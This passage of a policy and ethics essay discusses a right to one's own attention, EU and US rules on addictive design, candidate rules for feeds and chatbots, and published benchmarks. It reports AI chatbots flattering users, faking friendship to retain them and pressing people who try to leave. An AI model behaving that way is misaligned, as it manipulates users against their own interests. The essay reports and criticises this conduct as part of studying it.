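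The forecasts in *Digital Addiction* suggest that people have a fair idea of how long they will spend on their phones, but people can expect something without agreeing to it. Someone who leaves a bicycle unlocked in a rough street may expect it to be stolen, but that doesn't give the thief permission to take it. Most participants who could limit their use did so, which suggests that they expected the extra time without accepting it.

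Opening an app therefore seems to give permission for as much use as the person both expects and accepts. For someone browsing on a train, that could be the whole journey, and for the person in bed it was one clip and perhaps a few more. A company can't tell how much that is just from someone opening the app, but a stopping point would let the viewer renew or withdraw permission.

Campbell also complains that users don't know who buys their attention or at what price, and compares this with a surgeon who fails to inform a patient. That standard is too strict, since diners don't know what the restaurant paid for the fish. Viewers most need to know how long a visit is likely to last, which the company can usually predict better than they can. Tran would be more lenient about such gaps, because the bundle of rights in *The Right to Attention* includes a right to consent without being informed.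 On Tran's view, unlike Campbell's, someone who accepts the terms without reading them has made a valid bargain.

### How much the duty would forbid

Anyone who speaks in public wants somebody's attention, so a strong right to one's own attention could silence people. Caputo takes this objection seriously because a small and unpopular political group can't persuade anyone who refuses to notice it, and many societies have used shunning as a severe punishment. Newman expects a deadlock between the right to attention and a company's right to speak. If the right to speak always wins, the right to attention means nothing, and if the two have equal standing, neither side has a reason to give way.

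Courts have sometimes upheld rules that regulate how speakers get attention but not what they say. In 1989 the Supreme Court upheld New York City's control over the sound system at a Central Park bandshell, which stood near a lawn the city had set aside for quiet. The rule limited the musicians' volume regardless of what they sang. A rule about autoplay could work similarly, since it would treat a chemistry lecture and a clip of neighbours arguing alike.

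Chomanski's threshold excludes the small distractions of ordinary life, such as headlines and loud shirts. It includes roommates who noisily praise a board game while a student is trying to study. Chomanski thinks they violate her right, though not in a way that should concern the state. Aylsworth and Castro (2022) go further in *On the Duty to Be an Attention Ecologist*, arguing that people have duties to one another because mobile devices threaten autonomy. On that view, messaging a friend who is revising for an exam might be a small wrong. A rule against it makes sense between friends but would be absurd as a law, so anyone who wants a legal right has to defend something narrower.

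Campbell proposes to forbid only distractions that use supernormal stimuli, on the assumption that these are hard to ignore and normal stimuli are easy to ignore. That assumption does not always hold. Almost nobody can ignore a crying baby, which is a normal stimulus, while many people ignore the garish packaging in a sweet shop. Duties that depend on the situation, like those Kärki and Kurki describe, are easier to apply. For example, a duty not to work against a wish that a user has recorded, such as a time limit, would not restrict headlines or shirts.

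### Whether attention should be for sale

Some critics think better consent would not be enough, because the trade in attention itself is the problem. In *Is the Attention Economy Noxious?*, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham object to the trade as it now works. They use the philosopher Debra Satz's test, under which a market is noxious if it has harmful results and depends on people whose ability to choose is weak. They think the attention market meets both conditions, and suggest treating it somewhat like tobacco, with warnings for users and limits on children's access.

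Campbell raises a more fundamental objection, following the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson in holding that something is a proper commodity only if market norms should govern how people produce, exchange and enjoy it. Competition between restaurants improves the food, but competition for attention drives companies into every part of life that is still free of them. One California school district sold companies such as McDonald's and Coca-Cola the chance to advertise to its pupils, and in other districts the McDonald's logo appeared on report cards. People also get used to each technique, so companies need new places and stronger methods. Campbell would therefore use the law to end the business model, but let the platforms survive on subscriptions.

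Critics can object that the proposal is paternalistic. Campbell agrees, calling it "coercive paternalism," and points out that governments already ban the sale of organs and votes. But the objection doesn't apply to every protection. A law that required apps to enforce the limits people set for themselves would carry out those people's own decisions, while a ban on trading attention for services would also stop people who understand the trade and like it.

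Those people would lose more than some fun, which Campbell says is the most that users get out of the market. People can also learn to mend a tap from a free video site, and advertising pays for it on behalf of those who couldn't afford a subscription. Campbell replies that paying customers could subsidise a free version. That might work, but Campbell accepts that the free version would be inferior, and poorer users would be the ones left with it.

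Ending the sale of attention would also probably not end the competition for it. Campbell quotes Reed Hastings, then head of Netflix, as saying "We're competing with sleep, on the margin." Netflix was competing for attention even though it carried no advertising at the time and relied on subscriptions, the model Campbell recommends.

It is also not clear that selling attention is wrong in itself. Lifeguards and exam invigilators are paid mostly to keep watching. Societies allow this work but limit the hours and let workers quit, even when they have signed a contract. Similar limits on feeds would answer much of Campbell's worry about competition without abolishing the trade in attention, because each company would know that its rivals had to stop at the same point.

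Limits of that kind don't have to rest on an individual right. Newman thinks such rights would distract from the real question of how a society wants its attention used, and offers the Highway Beautification Act of 1965 as an alternative. Congress tried to remove advertising along the interstate highways because it thought the country would be better without it, and drivers didn't first have to prove that they owned their attention. At least one critic says the Act worked badly in practice. A collective decision would also help students who stay on TikTok only because their friends are there. A right that each student can waive does little for them, since each has a good reason to waive it as long as the others do.

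## How courts and legislators treat addictive design

Authorities in Europe and the United States have begun to impose duties on companies over addictive design, meaning features said to encourage compulsive or excessive use. Unlike a right that each user can waive, these duties apply whatever an individual user would agree to. Few of the rules mention attention. Officials and judges mostly have to describe the time users lose as a wrong that the law already recognises, such as an injury or a distorted consumer decision, and the wrong they choose determines whom the rule protects.

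### Health risks under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the serious risks their services create and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The listed risks include serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being, so a regulator can object to autoplay without showing that it deceived anyone.

In February 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design broke this law (European Commission, 2026). The features at issue were infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. The Commission thought TikTok had not properly assessed how these could harm users and had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as the time minors spend on the app at night. TikTok called the findings a false picture of its platform and said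 it would fight them. In July the Commission also reached preliminary findings against Meta, after opening proceedings over the effects of algorithms and addictive design on minors who use Instagram and Facebook.

After a preliminary finding, the company can see the evidence, reply to it and offer changes before the Commission decides whether to impose a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

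This approach treats time spent on an app only as evidence of a problem. Hours of scrolling after midnight matter because they suggest that children are losing sleep or control over their use of the app. If TikTok could show that its late-night viewers were healthy and well rested, most of the case against it would fail, even if all of them had meant to stop at eleven. The duty also concerns risks across a whole service, so harm to one person matters only as part of a pattern.

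The evidence that addictive design harms health is weaker than the evidence that it makes people spend more time on platforms than they want to. People who left Facebook for six weeks felt only slightly better, and a company's lawyers will probably point this out. But the regulator's task is easier than this suggests, because the Act requires platforms to address foreseeable risks even if no one has yet proved an injury.

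### Continuing to watch as a commercial decision

The Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law that the European Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, would replace a 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices that "pre-dated the data and attention economy", according to the Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on the proposal, and its rules would apply twelve months after the law entered into force, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

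Under the 2005 directive, a practice is unfair if it falls short of professional standards and is likely to lead the average consumer to make a "transactional decision", such as a purchase, that they would not otherwise have made. People scrolling through a free app buy nothing, so a company could argue that they made no such decision. Article 3(3) of the proposal would end that argument by treating the choice to continue using a service as a transactional decision. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points out that this interpretation had already developed under the old law. Writing it into the text is still useful, because companies could no longer dismiss it as one reading among several.

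For the person with the forty clips, this means that staying for the second clip was a decision, and a court could ask whether the app distorted it. The evidence might resemble the Netflix experiment, in which people watched less once autoplay was off.

But the directive's test also depends on whether a practice appreciably impairs people's ability to make an *informed* decision, and the proposal keeps the substance of that test. The test was written with misleading sales talk in mind, so it is awkward to apply to influence that people can see, such as autoplay. By the tenth clip, viewers know that an eleventh is coming, and more information about it wouldn't make them stop watching. Philosophers who think that manipulation must be hidden face much the same difficulty.

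Two other parts of the proposal may help. Article 10 would prohibit all traders from using online interfaces that are likely to "deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise distort their economic behaviour. An annex lists ten designs that would be illegal in all circumstances, including fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse their decisions. The ban on repeated attempts might cover a companion chatbot that keeps urging users to stay after they say goodbye, since leaving is presumably a decision, but a court would have to decide how many attempts count as repeated.

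The DSA Observatory (2026), in a policy brief published before the proposal, argued that rules aimed at individual decisions can't deal adequately with addictive design, because it wears people down and steers their goals over time. The same problem arose for a right to attention, since no single clip takes enough attention to count. Article 3(3) subjects each decision to stay on a service to legal review, but it doesn't specify how a judge should assess the combined effect of a year of such decisions.

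### The off switch

Article 17 of the proposal addresses the time people spend more directly. It recognises that autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and certain interactions with AI can encourage compulsive or excessive use, and it requires companies to let people turn such features off. *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the duty covers features a company designed to have this effect and those where it could reasonably have foreseen the effect. A company that failed to provide the switch would be acting unfairly by definition, and nobody would have to show that a user fell ill or misunderstood anything. In large cross-border cases, the Commission could fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

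The Commission also considered requiring companies to turn these features off by default for everyone. It decided against this partly because it would have disrupted business models and consumers' experience, according to Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser to the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026). Officials were already weighing the idea in early 2025, along with a wider definition of a transactional decision, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU major technology companies and industry associations engaged in lobbying efforts*.

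EDRi had asked for more than a switch in *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026). It wanted the law to presume that addictive design is unfair when it removes "disengagement cues" (roughly, stopping points), and to have features that encourage people to spend time or money turned off by default. Domínguez de Olazábal objects that the proposed switch leaves people to protect themselves from practices that companies deliberately design and test. She expects something like the cookie banner, where companies made the choice so tiresome that people resented the law requiring it. She also fears that a company might use the switch as a defence, by arguing that anyone who felt manipulated could have turned the feature off.

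The default matters more when fewer people change it. Suppose 60 out of 100 viewers would rather not have autoplay, and only one in ten people ever changes a setting. If autoplay is on by default, 6 of the 60 turn it off, and the other 54 may lose an hour a night to a feature they don't want. If it is off by default, all 60 get what they want, but 36 of the 40 who like autoplay go without it, a fairly small loss because they can start the next clip with a tap. On those numbers EDRi has the better argument, and turning autoplay off by default would be a mistake only if far more people liked it than disliked it.

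Domínguez de Olazábal cites a consultation in which 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features to be opt-in. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems because it excludes respondents who opposed action, and people who answer consultations tend to have strong views. It might be better to have a random sample of users choose, before they open the app, whether to turn on these features.

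The switch is still more useful than a reminder to use phones wisely, because it lets people record a considered preference that the company must obey. *Digital Addiction* found that most people who were offered a tool for limiting their use took it up, though researchers had guided them through it. Sibony and colleagues note that Article 29 would ban any conduct, including interface design, that undermines the new duties, so a company presumably couldn't hide the switch six menus deep or ask users every evening whether they had changed their minds.

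### Objections to the category

Critics on the other side think the law should not regulate these features at all. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, calls addictive design a "made-up category". ITIF (2026) says that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder, that the Commission could cite no clinical evidence that the listed features cause addiction, and that the Commission has confused addiction with attention and engagement. It adds that if a feature is addictive because it leads to "excessive" use, then perhaps any engaging medium is addictive too, "from books to television".

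ITIF is right about the diagnosis, but Article 17 doesn't depend on one. A viewer can want autoplay off without being ill. The category's name is unfortunate because it prompts a medical argument that isn't necessary to justify the rule.

The comparison with books is harder to answer. Article 17 would only require a switch to turn features off. It would not ban autoplay or restrict what a clip contains, so gripping serials would remain legal, as gripping novels are. A reader can already stop at the end of a chapter, and the switch would give a viewer something similar. But "excessive" needs a standard, and companies will reasonably want to know which features it covers. A report by a special panel on child safety, published by the European Commission, lists recommendation algorithms among addictive and harmful features, along with infinite scroll and autoplay. If the standard covers a feed's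 ranking, the switch would turn off most of the product.

The proposal would be clearer if it used the test Allcott and colleagues suggest, under which a feature is addictive if people would choose in advance not to have it. Companies could then answer ITIF's question by experiment, and books would mostly pass. "Excessive" would also mean "more than the person wanted" rather than "more than an official thinks is good for them."

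### What the Commission thinks lost time is worth

The Commission's impact assessment estimates that the new measures could prevent €13.7 billion in consumer losses each year, which Domínguez de Olazábal reports includes the value of lost time. Kitson (2026), in *EU to make addictive app features easier to switch off*, gives an official figure of €10.3 billion a year for the total cost of problematic digital practices to consumers. The measures can't prevent more loss than occurs, so the larger figure must include something the smaller one omits, and lost time is a likely candidate.

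The Commission's figure of €13.7 billion a year is roughly €30 for each of about 450 million people, and it covers harms ranging from subscription traps to late nights. The American estimate of $4.62 per person over three weeks comes to about $80 a year for overuse of social media alone. The two figures measure different things, since one is the whole loss and the other is the part that a law might prevent, but the Commission does not seem to have exaggerated.

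Putting a price on the time is a small step towards treating attention as something people can lose. In Kitson's report, Agustín Reyna of the European Consumer Organisation welcomed the proposal as a way to give people back control over how much "time and money" they spend online. In the legal text, though, the price helps to justify the law but doesn't entitle viewers to claim compensation from a platform such as TikTok for their time.

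### Dependence on chatbots in the KIDS Act

On 17 September 2026, eight weeks before proposing the Digital Fairness Act, the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, a separate law to protect minors online. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) observe in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that these two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen blamed online risks on business models that "treat our children's attention as a commodity", as quoted in Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Plans New Rules Targeting Addictive Design on TikTok, Meta*. The European Parliament had already asked for a ban on the most harmful addictive practices and for others, such as infinite scrolling and autoplay, to be off by default for minors, according to its *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*.

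The chatbot rules in the KIDS Act focus on emotional dependency, a narrower concern than attention. Roeingh (2026) explains in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that Article 14 covers AI companions and general chatbots that minors can use. Providers would have to avoid simulating personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". By default, a chatbot could not use what a minor had told it in earlier conversations unless safety required it. Social networks and games could not activate a built-in chatbot automatically or display it prominently to minors.

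The wrong here is dependence, which builds up slowly. Roeingh imagines a companion chatbot that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed them and promises always to be there. None of these messages looks harmful alone, but after some months the child may be relying on the chatbot at the expense of friends. Article 14 handles this better than a rule about single decisions because its test is the design's likely effect over time.

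It is much less clear how a provider could know which features are risky. The four-week ChatGPT trial found that a more engaging voice didn't make people more dependent after adjusting for time spent using it, so features that look risky may not be. Roeingh adds that Article 14 doesn't expressly address model training, although training can produce agreeable and affectionate replies that nobody designed. The limit on memory also has a drawback, since a child who wants help with the same essay on another day has to explain it all again.

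### The Los Angeles verdict

American plaintiffs have had the most success by proving an injury. On 25 March 2026 a jury in Los Angeles ordered Meta and Google's YouTube to pay $6 million to a young woman who had used Instagram and YouTube since childhood. She said the apps' design had addicted her and worsened her depression. The jury found Meta 70% responsible ($4.2 million) and YouTube 30% ($1.8 million).

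The jurors had to decide whether each company was negligent in designing or running its platform, whether it failed to warn of the danger, and whether its conduct was a substantial factor in harming the plaintiff. A negligent company could still win if its conduct was not a substantial factor, and Meta argued that her troubles had other causes, including her life at home. The judge later refused to overturn the verdict.

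Her lawyers focused on design because a federal law known as Section 230 generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. They complained about features like infinite scroll and autoplay, which work the same way whatever the clips contain. Like the complaint about the forty clips, hers doesn't depend on anything false or offensive in the videos. Appeal judges may not accept that design and content can be separated so cleanly. Infinite scroll through blank posts would hold nobody's attention for long, so a company can argue that any harm must have come partly from the content.

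The verdict matters for the many similar lawsuits over serious injuries, but it does little for people who merely stay up late. Negligence law compensates for damage, so a plaintiff who was otherwise well but proved that every hour on Instagram was unwanted would almost certainly have lost.

### State laws and free speech

State legislators can write a rule without waiting for anyone to be hurt. In 2024, California passed a law that bars companies from showing minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent, and New York passed a similar one. California's definition covers feeds that select or rank users' posts using information about the viewer or their device. It doesn't mention compulsion, distress or time spent, so whether a feed qualifies depends on how it is personalised, regardless of how hard teenagers find it to stop watching.

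NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, challenged California's law on First Amendment free speech grounds. The central issue is whether ranking posts is expression. In 2024, in *Moody v. NetChoice*, the Supreme Court said that a platform expresses itself when it chooses and arranges posts by its own content standards. The Court did not decide whether this also applies to feeds that respond only to users' behavior. In 2025, a federal appeals court blocked a rule about hiding like counts but declined to block most of California's rules on feeds, partly because whether a feed is expressive depends on how each company's algorithm works.

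The more a feed relies on predicted engagement alone, the weaker the company's claim that the feed is speech. X's formula is mostly a sum of predicted reactions. The labels it added in November for posts that push people to reply look more like an editorial judgement, so X might improve its legal position by giving engagement a little less weight.

Virginia regulated time directly with a law, set to take effect in January 2026, that limits children under 16 to one hour a day on each social media service unless a parent changes the limit. NetChoice also sued over this law. One objection to such a cap is that it applies regardless of what a child is watching, so it can cut off a chemistry lecture as well as a trivial video. It also applies to a child who planned to watch for two hours and wouldn't have regretted it.

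Laws on companion chatbots have mostly dealt with deception and safety. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) names statutes in California, New York and Connecticut, and notes that California's lets individuals sue. New York requires companions to tell users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human. California requires a similar message for users the company knows to be minors, along with a suggestion to take a break. The message may correct a false belief, and it also interrupts the conversation, which gives users a chance to stop, though three hours is a long time to wait for one. An earlier version of California's bill would have made companies take steps against unpredictable rewards and other ways of encouraging engagement, but legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed.

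### Which rules protect attention itself

The differences are easiest to see if the person with the forty clips is a healthy adult whom nobody deceived.

| Rule | What an authority or plaintiff must show | Would it help this viewer? |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | A foreseeable risk to well-being that the platform failed to reduce | Only indirectly |
| Unfair-practices test in the Digital Fairness Act | A distorted decision to stay | Possibly |
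| Article 17 of the same proposal | A feature likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use, with no off switch | Yes, if the viewer uses the switch |
| KIDS Act, Article 14 | A chatbot design likely to make minors dependent | No |
| Negligence in California | An injury that careless design helped to cause | No |
| Virginia's time limit | A child under 16 whose use exceeds the limit | No |

Virginia's limit protects time most directly, since it does not depend on illness, false belief or distorted choice. But it applies whether or not the child wanted to spend those hours on an app, so it is closer to a bedtime than to a right over one's own attention. Article 17 protects less time but gives more weight to what the person wants. Of these rules, only Article 17 would require a company to comply when an adult objects to a truthful, harmless feed simply because they don't want it to hold their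 attention. This is close to the integrity model of a right to attention, with the switch as the way to withdraw permission. However, the proposal leaves the features on until someone objects, so the person in bed would have had to find the switch before opening the friend's clip.

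## Rules an AI system could follow

An off switch helps only the people who find it in time. A feed that already followed a rule about attention would have served the person in bed better. Such a rule has to cover the interface and the company's choice of which version to release, as well as the ranking formula or the chatbot's model, because a company can use any of these to keep people using the product. Five candidate rules follow.

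| Short name | The rule | What to measure | Who could measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No engagement target | Do not use measured or predicted engagement to train the system, rank its output or choose between versions | The signals behind training, ranking and launch decisions | An auditor who can see the company's records |
| Considered preferences | Choose what the person would say they wanted, if they knew the facts and thought about it | Survey answers some time after use | An outside survey firm with a random sample of users |
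| Free exit | Once someone shows that they want to leave, do nothing to make leaving slower, less pleasant or more costly | What the system does after a goodbye | Anyone with an account |
| User limits | Do not exceed a limit the person has set, or press them to change it | Time over the limit, and prompts to extend it | The maker of the phone's operating system |
| Neutral baseline | Do not hold attention for longer than a specified plain design would | Time spent under each design in a randomised experiment | The company, with an outside check |

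### How to obey a rule and defeat it

A company that gives up its engagement target can still end up optimizing for engagement indirectly. It might train on users' ratings instead of watch time, which is roughly how GPT-4o learned to flatter people even though no one had asked for longer conversations. The rule is also too strict if taken literally. Tapping "not interested" is recorded behaviour, and a feed that ignored it would be worse at avoiding what people dislike.

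A system that optimizes for users' considered preferences may improve what they say about the service without improving the service itself. For example, a chatbot that flatters someone for a month may get an excellent review from them. A company can also skew the answers by asking at a good moment or by asking only current users, which leaves out everyone who quit because they disliked the service.

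The free-exit rule covers only what happens once a person tries to leave. Autoplay complies because it makes staying easier without making leaving harder. A streak also complies if what the user would lose by breaking it built up over the previous 200 days. The companion chatbot's promise of "one more thing" is a borderline case, since it offers a reason to stay. The rule should probably treat it as making leaving harder if the chatbot could have mentioned the thing before the user said goodbye.

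Time limits are easy to weaken. A company can make the setting hard to find, suggest a limit of six hours a day, or save its most gripping clips for the last five minutes so that more people ask for an extension. In the *Digital Addiction* experiment, people extended their limits so often that the limits lost more than half their effect.

The neutral-baseline rule has a simple formula:

average time with the design − average time with the baseline ≤ *δ*

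Here *δ* is a small allowance for chance. Like the boundary model's measure of influence on attention, the formula compares two designs without accounting for whether anyone minds the difference. A company could pass by choosing a baseline that already has autoplay. It could also pass because the formula averages across users. Suppose a new ranking shortens visits by 2 minutes for 90 people and lengthens them by 18 minutes for another 10. The average doesn't change, but those 10 people, who may be the least able to stop, spend a total of three more hours on the app. The rule would need a separate test for heavy users.

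### The rules on the five cases

| Case | No engagement target | Considered preferences | Free exit | User limits | Neutral baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke alarm | Allows | Allows | Forbids, if nobody can silence it | Forbids, if the sleeper set "do not disturb" | Forbids |
| Absorbing novel | Allows | Allows, except perhaps past bedtime | Allows | Allows | Forbids, if the baseline is a duller novel |
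| Truthful feed | Forbids, if it ranks by predicted engagement | Forbids after the planned stopping time | Allows | Allows, unless the viewer set a limit | Forbids, if people stay longer than with a plain list |
| False news story | Allows, unless a system picked it for clicks | Forbids | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Pleading chatbot | Depends on how the company trained it | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids, if a goodbye counts as a limit | Forbids |

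The considered-preferences rule gives the most sensible answers but is the hardest to apply, because no system can ask a viewer at midnight what they will think the next morning. It rules out the false story only if "considered" means "knowing the facts", since a reader surveyed an hour later still believes that the hospital is closing. The other four rules generally allow the story, but this is not a serious fault because a separate rule about honesty can deal with it.

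The neutral baseline does worst because it treats holding attention as bad in itself, and hardly anyone thinks a novel is bad because it holds a reader's attention. It would be more useful as a trigger for investigation. If a design kept people for longer than the baseline, the company would have to find out whether those people were glad of it.

The rules on free exit and user limits need an exception for emergencies. Otherwise they are modest and fairly easy to check, since both depend on a wish the person has expressed. The person with the forty clips expressed no such wish, so neither rule would have helped.

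### Ranking by surveys

Companies already use surveys to rank content. Cristos Goodrow (2021), then a vice-president of engineering at YouTube, wrote in *On YouTube's recommendation system* that the site asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars and counts only four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Few people answer, so YouTube trains a model to predict how everyone else would have responded. This is a compromise between engagement and considered preferences. The measure still counts minutes, so ten minutes of viewing rated four stars count twice as much as five minutes rated five stars.

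A survey can reverse the order of the two clips in the earlier ranking example. The engagement formula gave the clip of neighbours shouting about a parking space a score of 1.20 and the clip with advice on a dripping tap 0.65. Suppose 1,000 people watch each clip, and the company could ask all of them the next day whether it was worth their time. If 400 would say yes to the parking clip and 600 to the tap clip, a survey objective would pick the tap clip.

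But the company hears only from people who answer. Suppose the survey appears inside the app. The parking clip's fans are still in the app and enjoy giving their opinion, so 10% of them answer, compared with 3% of those who thought it a waste of time. Many people who found the tap clip useful have left to fix the tap, so only 4% of them answer, compared with 6% of those it didn't help.

| | Parking clip | Tap clip |
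|---|---|---|
| Would say yes | 400 of 1,000 | 600 of 1,000 |
| "Yes" answers received | 40 | 24 |
| "No" answers received | 18 | 24 |
| Share of answers that are "yes" | 69% | 50% |

The survey results now favor the parking clip, just as the engagement formula did, and a model trained on these answers would repeat the mistake for everyone. Collecting more answers the same way wouldn't help. The company would have to pay a small random group enough that nearly all of them replied, then check the ordinary survey against their answers.

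Milli and colleagues, whose audit found that Twitter's ranking amplified hostile posts, also tried ranking posts by what users said they wanted to see. This reduced anger and hostility to the other side, but the researchers warned that it might reinforce echo chambers. Another approach is to let users control the ranking instead of surveying them. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) reports that Kolluri and colleagues let users re-rank their own feeds in real time by 78 values, such as wisdom and usefulness. Response bias matters less when people set their own ranking, but anyone who never uses the controls still gets the ranking the company chose.

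### Inferring benefit from return visits

In *System-2 Recommenders* (2024), Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues proposed a way to learn what benefits people without asking them. They assume that a visit can bring someone back through impulse, which fades quickly, and through the value the person got from the visit, which fades slowly. The timing of return visits should then reveal how much of each there was.

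Suppose the pull of impulse halves every two hours and the pull of value halves every four days. The parking clip starts with 8 units of impulse and 1 of value, and the tap clip starts with 2 of impulse and 4 of value. After an hour, the parking clip still has the stronger total pull. After a day, the impulse is almost gone, and the total is about 0.8 for the parking clip and 3.4 for the tap clip. A company that counted only returns after the first day would therefore favour the tap clip.

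Agarwal and colleagues proved that, if their model is right, data on visits can separate visits driven by value from those driven by impulse, and they confirmed this on synthetic data. The model assumes that only value has a lasting effect, which may not hold for real people because habits last too. A person with a 200-day streak may come back on day 201 even if day 200 was no use to them. Return visits are better evidence of value in an app without streaks or notifications.

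### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the first field experiment to compare several alternative rankings across several platforms. The researchers randomly assigned 9,386 American volunteers to see either the usual ranking on Facebook, Reddit and X or one of five others for up to six months around the 2024 election. A browser extension intercepted the top 30 to 50 items of each feed and sent them to a server, which reordered, removed or added posts.

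Two of the rankings gave higher positions to posts that showed qualities such as compassion and curiosity, and one of these also gave lower positions to posts with insults or outrage. A third added posts that defied stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans. A fourth replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted supporters of both parties would value, and the fifth added news from 95 credible outlets.

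| Outcome, all five rankings combined | Effect |
|---|---|
| Active time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day |
| Active time on Reddit | −0.2 minutes a day |
| Active time on X | +0.32 minutes a day |
| Index of users' experiences on the platforms | −0.038 standard deviations |
| Index of hostility between parties | −0.027 standard deviations |
| Well-being | No significant effect |

The effects on use were tiny, between 12 and 22 seconds a day. Use rose on X, which is evidence against the assumption that a platform's own ranking already maximizes time spent. Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform can sometimes do better for society without losing business. Under a neutral-baseline rule with the usual feed as the baseline, their less hostile rankings would on average have broken the rule on X and followed it on Facebook, which is another reason to doubt that rule.

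People in the experiment reported slightly worse experiences, mostly because of the rankings that added news and challenged stereotypes. The researchers don't know why, but they suggest that the news may have been upsetting, or that the new posts displaced ones people valued. All the rankings followed experts' ideas of what would be good for society rather than what each user said they wanted, so the experiment doesn't test the considered-preferences rule. It does show that people don't automatically prefer a less hostile feed.

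The extension also worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones. Someone who spent less time on Facebook at their computer could have spent more time on it on their phone.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have written down

Chatbot companies have begun to publish rules for their models. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) includes a section called "No other objectives" that neither users nor developers can override. In the October 2025 version, a model must not "adopt, optimize for, or directly pursue" any goal beyond those its instructions entail. The list of examples begins with revenue and upselling for OpenAI. It doesn't include time spent, although it is open-ended.

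When OpenAI announced advertising in ChatGPT in January 2026, it promised that "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." The blogger Reece (2026), who quotes the promise, thinks that a company making money from advertisements will find it hard not to optimise for more of them. In March, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) described "No other objectives" as a commitment to optimise for user benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The word "non-beneficial" sensibly exempts time well spent, such as a long evening learning Spanish, but it makes the rule much harder to check because somebody has to decide which hours were beneficial.

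A rule about a model's goals isn't enough, because a model can retain users without aiming to. If a company tests two versions and keeps the one that people return to more, that version may tease and flatter simply because training left it with that style. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update on 16 March 2026 reduced ChatGPT's "teaser-style phrasing" such as "You'll never believe…", which is similar to promising one more thing. OpenAI doesn't explain where the phrasing came from, but a company interested only in longer conversations would have had little reason to reduce it.

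In October 2025, OpenAI added a section on reliance called "Respect real-world ties", which users and developers also can't override. A model may not engage a user in any relationship that undermines their "capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions", and it may not escalate emotional closeness on its own initiative. For example, if a user feels lonely tonight, the model may offer to talk, but it may not say it wishes it could hold them. A companion that answered a goodbye with "I exist solely for you" would almost certainly break this rule.

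The *Model Spec*'s closest equivalent to a rule about user limits applies to agents, which are models that carry out tasks such as booking a trip. An agent must work within a scope agreed with the user, which can include how much time it may spend. Every scope needs a "shutdown timer", after which the agent stops until the user confirms a new scope. OpenAI also lists the user's time among the things that generating text may consume, but ordinary conversation has no shutdown timer. Under the spec, the model should never quit a discussion of mental health. There are good reasons for this when someone is in distress, but it means that any stopping point has to come from the user or the app. OpenAI has added a feature to the app that prompts people to take a break during long sessions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it doesn't want ChatGPT to become a social media time sink*.

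Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, is closer to the considered-preferences rule. It asks Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is, someone we return to because they do us good and not out of compulsion. Claude should not encourage reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest, and reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn to write it. This rule handles the Spanish lesson and the code better than a ban on engagement would, but it requires Claude to judge what people would endorse, often after only a few messages.

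### Scoring chatbots

Written rules describe what a company intends. OpenAI says its *Model Spec* is partly a target, and in March 2026 it released tests to track how far its models fall short. Outsiders can run tests too. *SpecEval* (2025) checks models against their developers' published rules, and in its main analysis a developer's own model judges the answers. That is a fair test of consistency, but a model that can't detect clinginess will presumably pass its own clingy replies.

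Other tests look for retention tactics directly. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models with 660 prompts designed to bring out manipulative behaviour. It counted a reply as a user-retention tactic if the chatbot fostered a sense of friendship that was untrue to what it is. Meta's Llama 3 70B did this in 97% of the relevant conversations. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) used 368 prompts based on what people say about their AI companions. All four models it tested gave more replies that reinforced companionship than replies that kept a boundary.

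*HumaneBench* (2025), from the group Building Humane Technology, tested models on 800 scenarios under varying instructions. About two-thirds of the models became actively harmful when told to disregard people's well-being. This matters because companies that build companion apps write their own instructions. Even without that instruction to disregard well-being, nearly all the models did poorly at respecting users' attention, such as by encouraging more conversation when someone already showed signs of unhealthy use.

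Newer models have replaced most of the ones in these tests, so the scores are a poor guide to what people use now. A deeper limitation, which Vecchione and colleagues identify in safety testing generally, is that evaluators mostly judge replies one at a time, while reliance builds up over weeks. A chatbot could give an acceptable answer to every benchmark prompt and still become the only thing a person talks to. A short test is enough for the free-exit rule, though. Researchers could say goodbye to each new model a few hundred times, as De Freitas and colleagues did with companion apps, and publish its replies.

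### Would people enjoy themselves less?

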